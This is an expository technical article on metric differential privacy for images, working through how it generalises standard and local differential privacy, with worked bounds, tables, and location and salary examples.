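# Metric differential privacy for images and other continuous inputs, and how it differs from standard differential privacy

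## What does standard differential privacy promise, and why does it suit a single image badly?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on releasing information computed from personal data. It requires the released result to be almost the same whether or not any one person's record was included, so that a reader can learn very little about that person from it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* introduced the condition in 2006; the revised text is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017). The US Census Bureau has used a variant to publish commuting maps, and Google, Apple and Microsoft use versions of it to collect usage statistics. Metric differential privacy, introduced in 2013, generalises the condition to data such as locations, voices and images, where two inputs can differ slightly or enormously.

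*Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who photographs their own face and sends the picture to a company's server, where a neural network estimates their age and sends the number back. The sender wants the estimate but would rather not give the company a recognisable portrait, so the phone might first add random noise to the picture. Standard differential privacy defines exactly what this noise must achieve, but the requirement is so severe for a single photograph that images needed a generalised definition.

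### What the definition requires

A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a private input and releases an output. In the original setting the input is a dataset with one record per person, and two datasets are adjacent if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

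The probabilities come from the mechanism's random choices, so the inequality holds whatever the observer already knows. Setting δ to zero gives the standard, or pure, guarantee, whose strength depends only on ε. At ε = 0.1, an output is at most about 11% more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour. The limit rises to 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1 and 148 times as likely at ε = 5.

Two datasets "differ in one record" when one contains an additional person, as in the 2017 text, or when one record has a different value, as in the 2006 version. Changing a value amounts to removing one record and adding another, so a mechanism that satisfies ε-differential privacy under the 2017 definition satisfies 2ε-differential privacy under the 2006 one. Only the 2006 definition fits a photograph sent to a server, because the server can see that a picture has arrived.

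The δ term allows the e^ε bound to fail by a probability that must be very small. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the inequality even at ε = 0, yet it exposes about δn people in a dataset of n. Dwork and colleagues call this a "lottery" philosophy, find it unpalatable, and want δ to be much smaller than 1/n.

ε also limits how well an observer can tell from an output whether it came from D or D′. With δ = 0, the observer's rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms. For example, at ε = 1, an observer with a 5% false alarm rate can have a detection rate of at most about 14%. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a study of privacy guarantees for images, uses this interpretation to turn the definition into a limit on classifiers.

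For the simplest mechanism, take a hospital that wants to publish how many of its 10,000 patients smoke. Adding or removing one patient moves the count by at most 1. That number is the sensitivity of the query: the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input, where the unit here is one record. The hospital draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density (1/2b)·exp(−|y|/b) peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides, and adds it to the true count f(D). It sets the scale b to the sensitivity divided by ε, here 1/ε. For any published value t, the ratio of the densities under D and D′ is

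exp((|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|) / b) ≤ exp(|f(D) − f(D′)| / b) ≤ e^ε,

where the first step is the triangle inequality. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, so at ε = 1 the count is typically off by 1.4 patients, and it would be off by the same 1.4 in a hospital with ten million.

This promise is very useful, but only for questions about a group of people. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe a study that establishes that smoking causes cancer, after which an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record. The definition does rule out precise answers about one person. Dwork and Roth write that "questions about specific individuals cannot be safely answered with accuracy," and estimating age from one face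 is such a question.

Post-processing is any computation on a released output that does not consult the private input again, and it cannot weaken the guarantee. Each event after the computation corresponds to some set of outputs before it, and the inequality already holds for every set. If the computation uses random numbers of its own, the argument applies for each value they take, and averaging preserves the inequality. So neither an attacker with unlimited computing power nor an honest server with an excellent neural network can remove the noise.

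### With a curator and without one

The hospital in the example follows the central model, in which a trusted curator holds the raw records and adds noise only to what it publishes. The local model needs no trusted curator because each person randomises their own data before anyone else sees it. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) traces the local model to a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, in which respondents answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. Either response is at most twice as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, or vice versa, so ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.

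Formally, local differential privacy treats each person's data as a dataset with a single record. The inequality must then hold for every pair of possible inputs x and x′:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Removing the curator makes the count less accurate. If the 10,000 patients randomised their own answers at ε = 1, each telling the truth 73% of the time, the estimated number of smokers would be off by about 96 even after the best simple correction, compared with 1.4 for the curator's estimate. An error of 96 in 10,000 is still tolerable, and it shrinks as a share of the total as more people respond. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) lists the Chrome browser, Apple's operating systems, Google's Gboard keyboard and Windows 10 among the products that rely on local differential privacy, and describes them as systems for large-scale frequency monitoring. Each report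 is nearly useless alone, but the errors cancel across millions of reports.

The age estimator example, like the local model, assumes an untrusted server. But as Singh and colleagues point out, the service evaluates each picture independently and aggregates nothing, so errors don't cancel out.

The threat to a single image is also different. Central differential privacy most directly addresses membership inference, an attempt to learn whether a given person's record was in a dataset. This attack has little meaning for someone who has just sent a photograph to a server, because there is only one record and its presence is already known. The sender fears reconstruction, an attempt to recover the original input from what the mechanism released. *LDP-Slicing* (2026), which applies local differential privacy to images, defines reconstruction as recovering a perceptually similar picture. It also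 considers a related attack, in which the adversary has a public photograph and tries to determine whether it shows the same person as the privatised one.

### One image as the whole dataset

When the dataset is one photograph, changing one record means swapping that photograph for any other, so every pair of images is adjacent. The mechanism's output probabilities can therefore differ by at most the same factor, e^ε, whether the two images are shots of the same face taken a second apart or a cat and a dog.

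The Laplace recipe now requires much more noise. Suppose the phone computes the age and adds noise before sending the number. Swapping one face for another can change the answer from, say, 0 to 100 years, so the sensitivity is 100, compared with 1 in the hospital example. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 141 years.

Authors disagree about whether this is a defect. *LDP-Slicing* presents the all-pairs requirement as an advantage because it gives a stronger guarantee and needs no definition of neighbouring datasets. Singh and colleagues find it too restrictive for a prediction service and say that achieving both good utility and privacy under it is "impossible". Whether the requirement is suitable depends largely on what is secret. In *Picture the Epsilon*, the private input is an identity label. The mechanism draws an image of that person and releases a transformed version,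 and every two identities are adjacent, however similar or different the faces look. A uniform bound is reasonable there because the aim is to hide who the person is, and the recipient needs none of that information. It suits the age estimator less well because the same picture contains both the trait the server needs and the details the sender wants to hide, and the definition puts one bound on both.

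### A ceiling on accuracy

"Impossible" can be made into a number. Suppose an image belongs to one of k classes, all equally likely, and a server tries to name the class from the output of an ε-locally-private mechanism. Then its accuracy is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

The proof uses only the definition. Write q(j|i) for the probability that the server answers j when the true class is i, averaged over the images in class i. Because the server's answer is post-processing, the probabilities of the answer j for any two images differ by at most a factor of e^ε. This bound still holds after averaging over each class, so q(j|i) ≥ e^(−ε) · q(j|j) for every i and j.

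Now add up q(j|i) over all k true classes and all k answers. For each true class the answers have total probability 1, so the whole sum is k. Grouping the same sum by answer, each j contributes q(j|j) from the correct class and at least e^(−ε) · q(j|j) from each of the k − 1 wrong ones. Hence

k ≥ [1 + (k − 1)·e^(−ε)] · Σ_j q(j|j).

When the classes are equally likely, the accuracy A is (1/k) · Σ_j q(j|j), so the right-hand side is [1 + (k − 1)·e^(−ε)] · kA. Dividing both sides by k and rearranging gives the ceiling.

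In *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) derived this bound as a special case of one that also covers other patterns of adjacency. Their example is a database query whose answer is one of six cities, all adjacent to one another. At ε = ln 2, the upper bound is 2/7, or about 0.29. A mechanism that adds noise as if the cities lay along a line reaches only 0.22.

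The ceiling falls quickly as the number of classes grows:

| Equally likely classes | Blind guess | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.13 |

The proof makes no assumptions about the network, the training set or how the picture is encoded, so improving them cannot raise these figures. Accuracy of 90% is possible only if ε is at least ln(9(k − 1)), which is 4.4 for ten classes and 9.1 for a thousand.

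The bound is also attainable. Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016), in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy*, analyse k-ary randomised response, which reports the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other labels at random. If the phone could classify the picture perfectly and then randomise the label this way, the server would receive the right label as often as the bound permits. But if the phone can already classify the picture, there is little reason to use a server, so the one mechanism sure to reach the bound is of no use to the person in the example.

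"Impossible" is therefore too strong in general, since a ten-class service could in principle be right 94% of the time at ε = 5. But the same setting can also reveal a lot to other observers. Someone who starts out thinking it 1% likely that the sender transmitted photograph A and 99% likely that it was photograph B may end up 60% sure of A. The ceiling on accuracy is the same whether the k equally likely alternatives are classes or particular photographs, so it also applies to reconstruction, which Gonze and colleagues model as a single guess at the exact input. An attacker who has narrowed the field to ten equally likely portraits can be right up to 94% of the time at ε = 5. An attacker facing a million equally likely portraits succeeds at most once in about 6,700 tries, so even a large ε gives some protection against someone who starts out knowing nothing. Local differential privacy limits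 how much information passes, but it cannot favour the age of a face over the identity of its owner.

The result is an upper limit, and a mechanism that spreads noise over a whole picture may fall far short of it. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) instead derives a minimum probability that a given classifier keeps its correct answer. The result also assumes that all classes are equally likely. If 30% of pictures belong to one class, a server that always names that class is right 30% of the time without looking at any picture. For unequal classes, the leakage bound from Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, implies that the mechanism can multiply the success rate of the best blind guess by at most k·e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), which is 2.3 for ten classes at ε = 1. Allowing a δ raises the original limit for equally likely classes only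 to (e^ε + (k − 1)δ)/(e^ε + k − 1), a negligible change for any defensible δ. That limit applies to one picture at a time. For estimating how common each label is in a population, Kairouz and colleagues find that n randomised labels at ε close to ln k are about as informative as n/4 unrandomised ones.

Standard differential privacy suits a single picture badly because it requires every pair of pictures to be equally hard to tell apart. Researchers on location privacy had met this problem by 2013. *SoK* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of metric differential privacy, recounts that the standard definition left phone users unable to tell a service anything useful about where they were. *Inference Privacy* (2024) generalises local differential privacy for the queries that users send to a trained model, and still finds that stronger privacy often reduces utility. The sender of the photograph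 needs a guarantee that hides fine detail but preserves coarse content, so that two similar portraits are hard to tell apart while a child's face and a pensioner's remain different enough for the server to perform its task. Metric differential privacy attempts this by replacing the fixed factor e^ε with e^(ε·d(x,x′)), where d(x,x′) is a chosen distance between the two images.

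## What is metric differential privacy, and what does it stop an observer from learning?

A mechanism M satisfies metric differential privacy if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x,x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The metric guarantee covers every pair of inputs, as the local guarantee does, but its exponent grows with the distance d(x,x′) between them. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) describes the effect as "protecting precise values while allowing disclosure of coarser information."

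Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013) introduced the definition in *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics*, under the names d-privacy and d_X-privacy. Their version has no ε and uses the distance itself as the exponent. Multiplying the distance by a constant strengthens or weakens the protection, and the result is still a metric. Many later papers write the constant separately as ε, as above, and Xie and colleagues report that "metric differential privacy" has since become the standard name. In this form ε is an amount per unit of distance, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the metric and its scale. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) calls on authors to state both together with ε.

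### Why the distance has to be a metric

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues start with a number for each pair of inputs, which they call the distinguishability level, and ask what properties it should have. The level between an input and itself should be zero. The level should be the same in both directions, because telling A from B is the same task as telling B from A. If two inputs are each hard to tell from a third, they should also be hard to tell from each other. Of the several rules that could express this last requirement, the 2013 paper uses the triangle inequality, under which the level between two inputs is at most the sum of their levels with the third.

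The sum is a natural choice because the probabilities already obey it. Applying the definition twice, through any third input z, gives

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x,z)) · Pr[M(z) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·(d(x,z) + d(z,x′))) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Suppose a dissimilarity score puts x and x′ at a distance of 5 from each other, but each at a distance of 1 from z. With ε = 0.5, the direct bound for x and x′ is a factor of 12.2, but combining the bounds for x and z and for z and x′ gives a factor of 2.72. A score that breaks the triangle inequality therefore still gives a valid guarantee, but its direct bounds for some pairs understate the protection.

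The definition also allows two extremes that an ordinary metric excludes. If two inputs are infinitely far apart, the inequality places no limit on the pair, and an observer may be able to tell them apart with certainty. If a service can safely reveal whether it received a face or a receipt, it could set an infinite distance between faces and receipts and keep distances finite within each group. At the other extreme, if two different inputs are at distance zero, every output must be equally likely under both. For example, suppose two files hold the same picture but carry different location tags. If d compares only the pixels, the files are at distance zero, and the mechanism's output cannot depend on the tag. The 2013 results allow infinite distances but, for simplicity, exclude zero distances between different inputs. Zero distances matter for neural networks, which can map two different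 images to the same vector.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also left a version with δ to future work. *FedXDS* (2026) uses one for image embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes from pictures. It adds the same δ to the right-hand side at every distance, so the probability of some output may differ by δ even between two almost identical images.

### Earlier uses of a distance

The 2013 paper credits two lines of earlier work, one of which came from research on programming languages. In 2010, Reed and Pierce's *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* presented a language whose type system automatically guarantees that a program is differentially private. In 2012, Barthe, Köpf and colleagues published a logic for proving the same property. Such proofs use distances to track how far apart two inputs can get as they pass through each step of a program. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues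 were instead interested in what a different distance would mean for the person whose data the mechanism handles.

The other line of work came from research on fairness. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) considered a company that sorts people into categories, for instance to decide which credit card to offer them. They assumed a distance d that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and required that people separated by a small distance have similar chances of each outcome. In one version of this condition, the chances may differ by a factor of at most e^d, which is the same inequality as in d-privacy. Fairness and privacy overlap here because an outcome that hardly depends on a difference between two people also reveals little about that difference.

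Dwork, Hardt and colleagues say that justifying access to a suitable distance is one of the most challenging parts of their fairness framework, and they want the distance to be public and open to debate. Metric differential privacy has the same difficulty, because a mechanism can satisfy the inequality for a distance that has little to do with what the sender wants to hide.

### Paris but not the street

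The first well-known application was location privacy. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) took d to be the straight-line distance between two points on a map and named the resulting guarantee geo-indistinguishability. Its example is a user in Paris who asks an online service for nearby restaurants. The service needs the user's approximate location but not the street, so the phone sends a randomly displaced position, with longer displacements exponentially less likely.

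Andrés and colleagues explain the guarantee by having a user choose a radius r and the largest exponent ℓ acceptable within it, then set ε = ℓ/r. If ℓ is ln 2 and r is 200 metres, any reported position is at most twice as likely from one spot as from another 200 metres away. The permitted factor doubles with every further 200 metres, reaching 32 at one kilometre and about a million at four kilometres. The guarantee therefore makes it hard for the service to work out which street the user is on, but does almost nothing to stop it from working out whether the user is in Paris or London.

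Geo-indistinguishability avoids a weakness of older methods, which hid the true position among a set of decoys. An attacker can discard any decoys they know to be implausible, such as points in the Seine. Geo-indistinguishability is a condition on the mechanism alone, so it holds whatever the attacker already knows, although that knowledge still affects what they can conclude.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also considered smart electricity meters, whose output is a long list of numbers and so is closer to an image than a map position, which has only two coordinates. Some meters send a reading every two seconds, which is enough to work out which film a household is watching. They define the distance between two lists as the largest gap between corresponding readings, because the electricity company already knows every reading roughly and the aim is to blur all of them at once. Adding up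 the gaps would suit a different threat, in which the company knows all but one of the readings exactly.

### Three pairs of photographs

Suppose a phone adds noise to photographs and satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0.5 per unit of Euclidean distance. An observer sees the output and wants to know which of two photographs it came from. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the output equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two photographs. Metric differential privacy caps this ratio at e^(ε·d). For pairs at distances of 0.2, 2 and 10, the most that an observer's confidence in the favoured photograph can rise to is as follows:

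| Distance | ε·d | Largest factor | From 50% | From 10% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 11% | 91% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 23% | 96% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 99% | 94% | 99.9% |

These are worst cases. A particular output may shift the odds much less, or shift them towards the wrong photograph.

The column for even odds gives the same information as the definition. In *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017) proved for locations that the guarantee holds if and only if an observer who starts from even odds always has at least a 1/(1 + e^(ε·d)) chance of error. No such minimum holds for all starting beliefs, because an observer who is already justifiably 90% sure has at most a 10% chance of error before seeing anything.

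Oya and colleagues used this formula to criticise how people choose ε. They considered two places half a kilometre apart with ε = 2 per kilometre, which gives the 73% in the table, and found it difficult to call this "high indistinguishability". They also found no agreement in the literature about what exponent counts as private. Published values within the protected radius ranged from ln 1.4 to ln 10. If the two places are equally likely beforehand, an observer can guess correctly up to 58% of the time at the lowest value and up to 91% at the highest. Calling two photographs "indistinguishable" likewise tells a reader very little without the corresponding chance of a correct guess.

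The limits in the table are for a single release. If the phone sends the same photograph again with fresh noise, the exponents add, as Andrés and colleagues show for repeated reports of a location. After ten releases, the pair at distance 0.2 has a total exponent of 1, and the observer's limit rises from 52% to 73%.

### Why halving every distance strengthens the guarantee

If every distance in the example were half as large and ε stayed at 0.5, the permitted factors would fall to 1.05, 1.65 and 12.2. An observer who started with even odds could then reach at most 51%, 62% and 92% confidence. Shrinking the distances increases privacy because the definition allows an observer to tell two inputs apart more easily the further apart they are. The mechanism generally needs more noise to meet this stricter requirement.

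Chatzikokolakis and colleagues state that if one metric is no larger than another for every pair of inputs, a mechanism that satisfies the guarantee for the smaller metric also satisfies it for the larger. If each metric is smaller for some pairs, neither guarantee implies the other in general. This will often be the case for two image metrics, because a slight camera shift can change many pixels without changing the content.

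The value of ε depends on the unit of distance. Andrés and colleagues point out that ε = 0.1 per metre is the same guarantee as ε = 100 per kilometre. Someone who rescales the distances but still quotes the old ε is claiming a different guarantee for the same noise, and if the new distances are smaller, that claim may be false.

### Replacing the photograph with a similar one

The odds example involves only two candidate photographs. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved two results that hold for any number of candidates and any beliefs the observer has about them. The observer starts with a prior π, which assigns a probability to every possible input, and after seeing the output uses Bayes' rule to update π to a posterior σ.

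One result compares what the observer learns from a photograph with what they would learn if the phone first replaced it with something similar. A hiding function φ specifies the replacement for every possible photograph. It might smooth out a scar or blur a badge on a jacket. Let d(φ) be the largest distance between any photograph and its replacement. Let σ₁ be the observer's posterior when the mechanism runs on the original, and σ₂ the posterior that the same output would justify if the mechanism had run on the replacement. For every set of photographs, the probabilities under σ₁ and σ₂ differ by a factor of at most e^(2d(φ)). Here d already includes ε, as in the 2013 paper. If ε is written separately, the exponent is 2ε·d(φ).

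The 2 comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior probability of x as

σ(x) = Pr[M(x) ∈ S]·π(x) / Σ_y Pr[M(y) ∈ S]·π(y).

Hiding replaces M(x) with M(φ(x)) in the numerator, which changes the numerator by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(φ)). Every term in the denominator also changes by at most this factor. In the worst case, the numerator and denominator change in opposite directions, so the ratio changes by a factor of e^(2ε·d(φ)).

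If the retouching never moves a photograph by more than 0.2, and ε = 0.5 as before, the factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22. An observer who would be 50% sure of some conclusion with the retouching would be between 41% and 59% sure after seeing the same output without it. So the sender would gain little by removing the scar first. If φ instead replaced each portrait with a picture at distance 10, the factor would be about 22,000, and the bound would be too loose to be useful. Andrés and colleagues make the same point with a hiding function that moves people from Paris to London.

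### An observer who already knows roughly what the photograph shows

The other result compares the observer's beliefs before and after seeing the output. These can differ greatly, because the mechanism is supposed to reveal something. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues therefore consider an informed observer, who already knows that the secret photograph lies in some neighbourhood N. When the observer's prior and posterior are restricted to N and rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities they assign to any set of photographs within N differ by a factor of at most e^(d(N)), where d(N) is the largest distance between two photographs in N. With ε written separately, the bound is e^(ε·d(N)).

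Within N, the posterior probability of x divided by its prior probability equals Pr[M(x) ∈ S] divided by a weighted average of Pr[M(y) ∈ S] over all y in N. Each term in this average is within a factor e^(ε·d(N)) of the numerator, so the average is too, which gives the bound. The 2 from the earlier bound does not appear because the prior stays fixed and only one quantity has to be compared with the average.

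If the observer knows the photograph is one of ten frames from a burst, all within 0.2 of one another, and considers them equally likely, the output can raise the probability of any one frame from 10% to about 11%. If the candidates were instead portraits of ten different people, up to 10 apart, the same mechanism could allow a rise to 94%, the same limit as under local differential privacy at ε = 5.

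This second result is equivalent to the definition if it holds for all priors and for enough neighbourhoods. Suppose a neighbourhood contains only x and x′, and the prior puts almost all its weight on x′. The posterior probability of x divided by its prior probability is then almost exactly Pr[M(x) ∈ S]/Pr[M(x′) ∈ S], so limiting what the informed observer learns also limits this ratio. The hiding result has a similar converse when the set of hiding functions is rich enough.

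### What an observer can still learn

Both results allow the observer to learn something. The hiding result compares two posteriors, and both may be very different from the prior. As with the smoker whose premiums rise because of a study, the observer may reach a damaging conclusion that hiding would not have prevented. Suppose an attacker knows that the sender is either a child or that child's grandparent. An output that reveals an approximate age identifies the sender, whether or not the phone smoothed out a scar first.

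The informed-observer result limits what someone can learn about the position of the secret within N, but not how much the output can reveal about whether the secret is in N at all. An observer might think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the photograph belongs to a certain group of similar portraits before seeing the output, and be nearly certain of it afterwards. To cover this case, N has to include every photograph the observer considers possible. Oya and colleagues state the result in this form for locations, with the exponent equal to ε times the greatest distance between any two places the observer considers possible. When the possibilities are widely spread, the limit is very loose.

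Andrés and colleagues argue that no useful mechanism can close this gap. They describe an attacker who knows that a user is at an airport, but not which one. A reported location accurate enough for finding a nearby restaurant reveals the city, which is enough to identify the airport. The guarantee permits this because the airports are far apart, and it lets an observer distinguish distant locations. Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014), in *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, accept the same limitation and note that only a huge amount of noise would prevent the inference.

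Standard differential privacy has the same limitations, since both results generalise older ones about databases. In the database versions, the hiding function overwrites one person's value, and the informed observer knows every record except one. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) treats assuming this strong adversary and comparing two posteriors as separate ways to ensure that a change in belief reflects information about one individual rather than general knowledge. In a single photograph, age and identity are both facts about one individual, so only the choice of d can separate what the server may learn from what it may not.

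### A fixed bound within a radius

Some papers use a simpler condition, the radius-limited guarantee. It requires

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

for all pairs with d(x,x′) ≤ R, and promises nothing directly about pairs further apart. Here ε is a pure number again. *Inference Privacy* adopts this form and lets users choose the radius. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) sets the radius to 1 in its definition of adjacent inputs.

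The graded bound implies the fixed one. If a mechanism satisfies metric differential privacy with ε per unit of distance, then every pair of inputs within distance R has an exponent of at most εR. *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (2015) gives the corresponding result for Lipschitz privacy, a slightly stricter relative of metric differential privacy. With ε = 0.5 and R = 2, every pair within the radius has a factor of at most 2.72. But the fixed bound omits the extra protection for close pairs. For photographs at distance 0.2, the graded guarantee limits the factor to 1.11, while the fixed bound limits it only to 2.72.

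A fixed bound within a radius does not guarantee stronger protection for photographs that are closer together. Suppose the phone reports only whether a photograph is brighter than some threshold, and reports correctly 73% of the time. Each answer is at most e times as likely under one photograph as under any other, so the mechanism satisfies the radius-limited guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0 for any radius. But if brightness varies continuously, two photographs on opposite sides of the threshold can be arbitrarily close, and an answer can still be about e times as likely under one as under the other. This violates metric differential privacy for any finite ε per unit of distance, because the allowed ratio, e^(ε·d), approaches 1 as the distance d approaches zero.

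The fixed bound also implies a weaker bound for pairs more than R apart. *Inference Privacy* proves this by placing intermediate points on a straight line between the two inputs, with neighboring points no more than R apart. Applying the bound at each step multiplies the factors, so the exponent for a pair at distance D is at most ε times the number of steps, which is D/R rounded up. With ε = 1 and R = 2, a pair at distance 10 needs five steps and gets a factor of 148, the same as in the graded example. A pair at distance 2.1 needs two steps and gets 7.39, compared with 2.86 under the graded guarantee.

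The smallest number of steps between two inputs is a distance, if pairs with no sequence of steps between them count as infinitely far apart. When δ is zero, the radius-limited guarantee is therefore metric differential privacy for this distance. The 2013 definition thus already includes the *Inference Privacy* framework without δ, although the paper calls its framework a "more robust generalization" of metric differential privacy.

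The chain also requires the intermediate points to be valid inputs. The midpoint between two portraits is a blend of the two faces, not a real photograph. A mechanism that adds noise to pixels accepts the blend and satisfies the bound there, so the chain holds. If a mechanism accepts only pictures from a fixed collection, the collection may have gaps wider than R, and the radius-limited guarantee gives no bound across them. The graded guarantee still applies because it covers every pair directly.

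Chaining gives a much weaker guarantee when δ is positive. Over h steps, δ grows by a factor of (e^(hε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), because each step multiplies the δ accumulated so far by e^ε and adds another δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, five steps raise it to about 0.0009. After thirteen steps it exceeds 1, and the inequality no longer restricts anything because no probability is larger than 1. With R = 2, chaining therefore guarantees no protection for photographs more than 24 apart.

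## How does metric differential privacy differ from standard differential privacy?

Standard differential privacy is metric differential privacy with the Hamming distance, which is the number of records in which two datasets differ. Adjacent datasets are at distance 1, so the metric bound e^(ε·d) gives them the usual factor e^ε. The standard definition directly bounds only adjacent datasets, but applying it to one changed record at a time gives a factor of at most e^(kε) for k changes. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that this is the metric bound at Hamming distance k. For example, if 20 hospital patients changed their answers about smoking, the probability of publishing any particular count at ε = 0.1 could grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

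Local differential privacy is the case where any two different inputs are at distance 1, however much they differ. The Hamming distance also ignores how much each record changed and counts only the number of changed records.

The choice of distance is separate from who adds the noise. Xie and colleagues stress that metric guarantees exist both with and without a trusted curator, although most applications have no curator. Athanasiou, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2025) explain in *Enhancing Metric Privacy With a Shuffler* that a curator helps for the same reason as in standard differential privacy. If one of n people changes their value by one unit, the average moves by only 1/n. Noise that would give a single value a guarantee of ε per unit therefore gives ε/n per unit when the curator adds it to the average.

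| | Standard, with a curator | Local | Metric, as usually applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | One person's whole record | The whole input | Differences between nearby inputs |
| Bound on pairs | e^ε for one changed record, e^(kε) for k | e^ε for every pair | e^(ε·d) for every pair |
| Unit of ε | None | None | One over the unit of distance |
| Usual trust model | Trusted curator | No curator | No curator |
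| Main attack addressed | Membership inference | Any inference about the input | Precise reconstruction of the input |

### When the metric version is stronger

Whether the metric guarantee is weaker than the standard one depends on the scale of the distance. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues consider a database of salaries, assumed here to range from 0 to 1 million. Standard differential privacy gives the same factor e^ε whether one person's salary changes from 0 to 1 million or from 20,000 to 20,001.

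The Manhattan distance between two databases adds up the changes in value across all records. The normalised Manhattan distance divides this total by the largest possible change in one value, here 1 million. One person's change then counts for at most 1, so the distance never exceeds the Hamming distance. Since a guarantee for a smaller metric implies the guarantee for a larger one, the normalised version implies standard differential privacy with the same ε. It also protects small changes better. At ε = 1, changing a value from 20,000 to 20,001 changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.000001, compared with 2.72 under the standard guarantee.

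For some queries, this extra protection requires no additional noise. For example, the sum of all salaries has a sensitivity of 1 million under the Hamming distance, because one person's salary can change by that much. Under the normalised distance, a change of t in one salary moves the sum by t and the database by t/1,000,000, so the sensitivity is again 1 million. Laplace noise of scale 1,000,000/ε therefore satisfies both guarantees. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that the same holds for averages and percentiles, including the minimum, median and maximum. None of these answers moves by more than the change in one person's value, and each can move by the full range in the worst case.

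For a query that counts the people earning more than 50,000, however, a raise from 50,000 to 50,001 changes the answer by 1 while moving the database by only a millionth. The sensitivity rises from 1 under the Hamming distance to 1 million under the normalised one, and the noise has to rise with it. The stronger guarantee is therefore available without extra noise only for queries whose answers change gradually with the data.

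The metric also affects which queries have a universally optimal mechanism, meaning one that serves every user at least as well as any other mechanism with the same guarantee. This must hold whatever users believed beforehand and however they weigh errors, as long as they never prefer a larger error to a smaller one. Under standard differential privacy, essentially only counting queries have such a mechanism. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues found that sums, averages and percentiles also have one under the normalised Manhattan distance. It uses a discrete version of Laplace noise, cut off at the ends of the range of possible answers.

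If D is the largest distance between any two possible photographs, a metric guarantee with ε per unit of distance implies local differential privacy with parameter ε·D. Suppose each photograph has 100 × 100 grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. A black photograph and a white one are 100 apart in Euclidean distance, so ε = 0.5 per unit implies local differential privacy only at ε = 50, which allows the probability of an output to differ between the two by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. To imply local differential privacy at ε = 1, the metric guarantee would need ε = 0.01 per unit.

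### Protecting a date to within five days

Without normalisation, the Manhattan distance gives a weaker guarantee than standard differential privacy for large changes, but requires less noise. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues illustrate this with a social network that wants to publish the earliest registration date among users who meet some criterion. Each date is a number of days since 1 January 2000, between 0 and about 5,000. The dates are not sensitive in themselves, but the published date should not reveal whether a particular person meets the criterion.

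Changing one user's date can move the earliest date by up to 5,000 days, so the sensitivity under the Hamming distance is 5,000. Under the Manhattan distance it is 1, because changing a date by t days moves the earliest date by at most t days. In the 2013 example, the guarantee is ε/5 per day, so if two databases differ by 5 days in one date, the probabilities of any output differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The Laplace noise then has scale 5/ε, instead of 5,000/ε under the standard guarantee. At ε = 0.3, half of all published dates would fall within 12 days of the truth. Under the standard guarantee, half would fall within about 32 years, which is more than twice the whole range of dates.

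The standard guarantee would keep the factor at 1.35 however much one date changed. With the metric guarantee, the factor is 1.35 for a change of 5 days, 6 for 30 days and about 3 billion for a year. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argue that making dates within 5 days of each other hard to tell apart can be enough to prevent someone from being identified, but this requires several users to have registered at about the same time.

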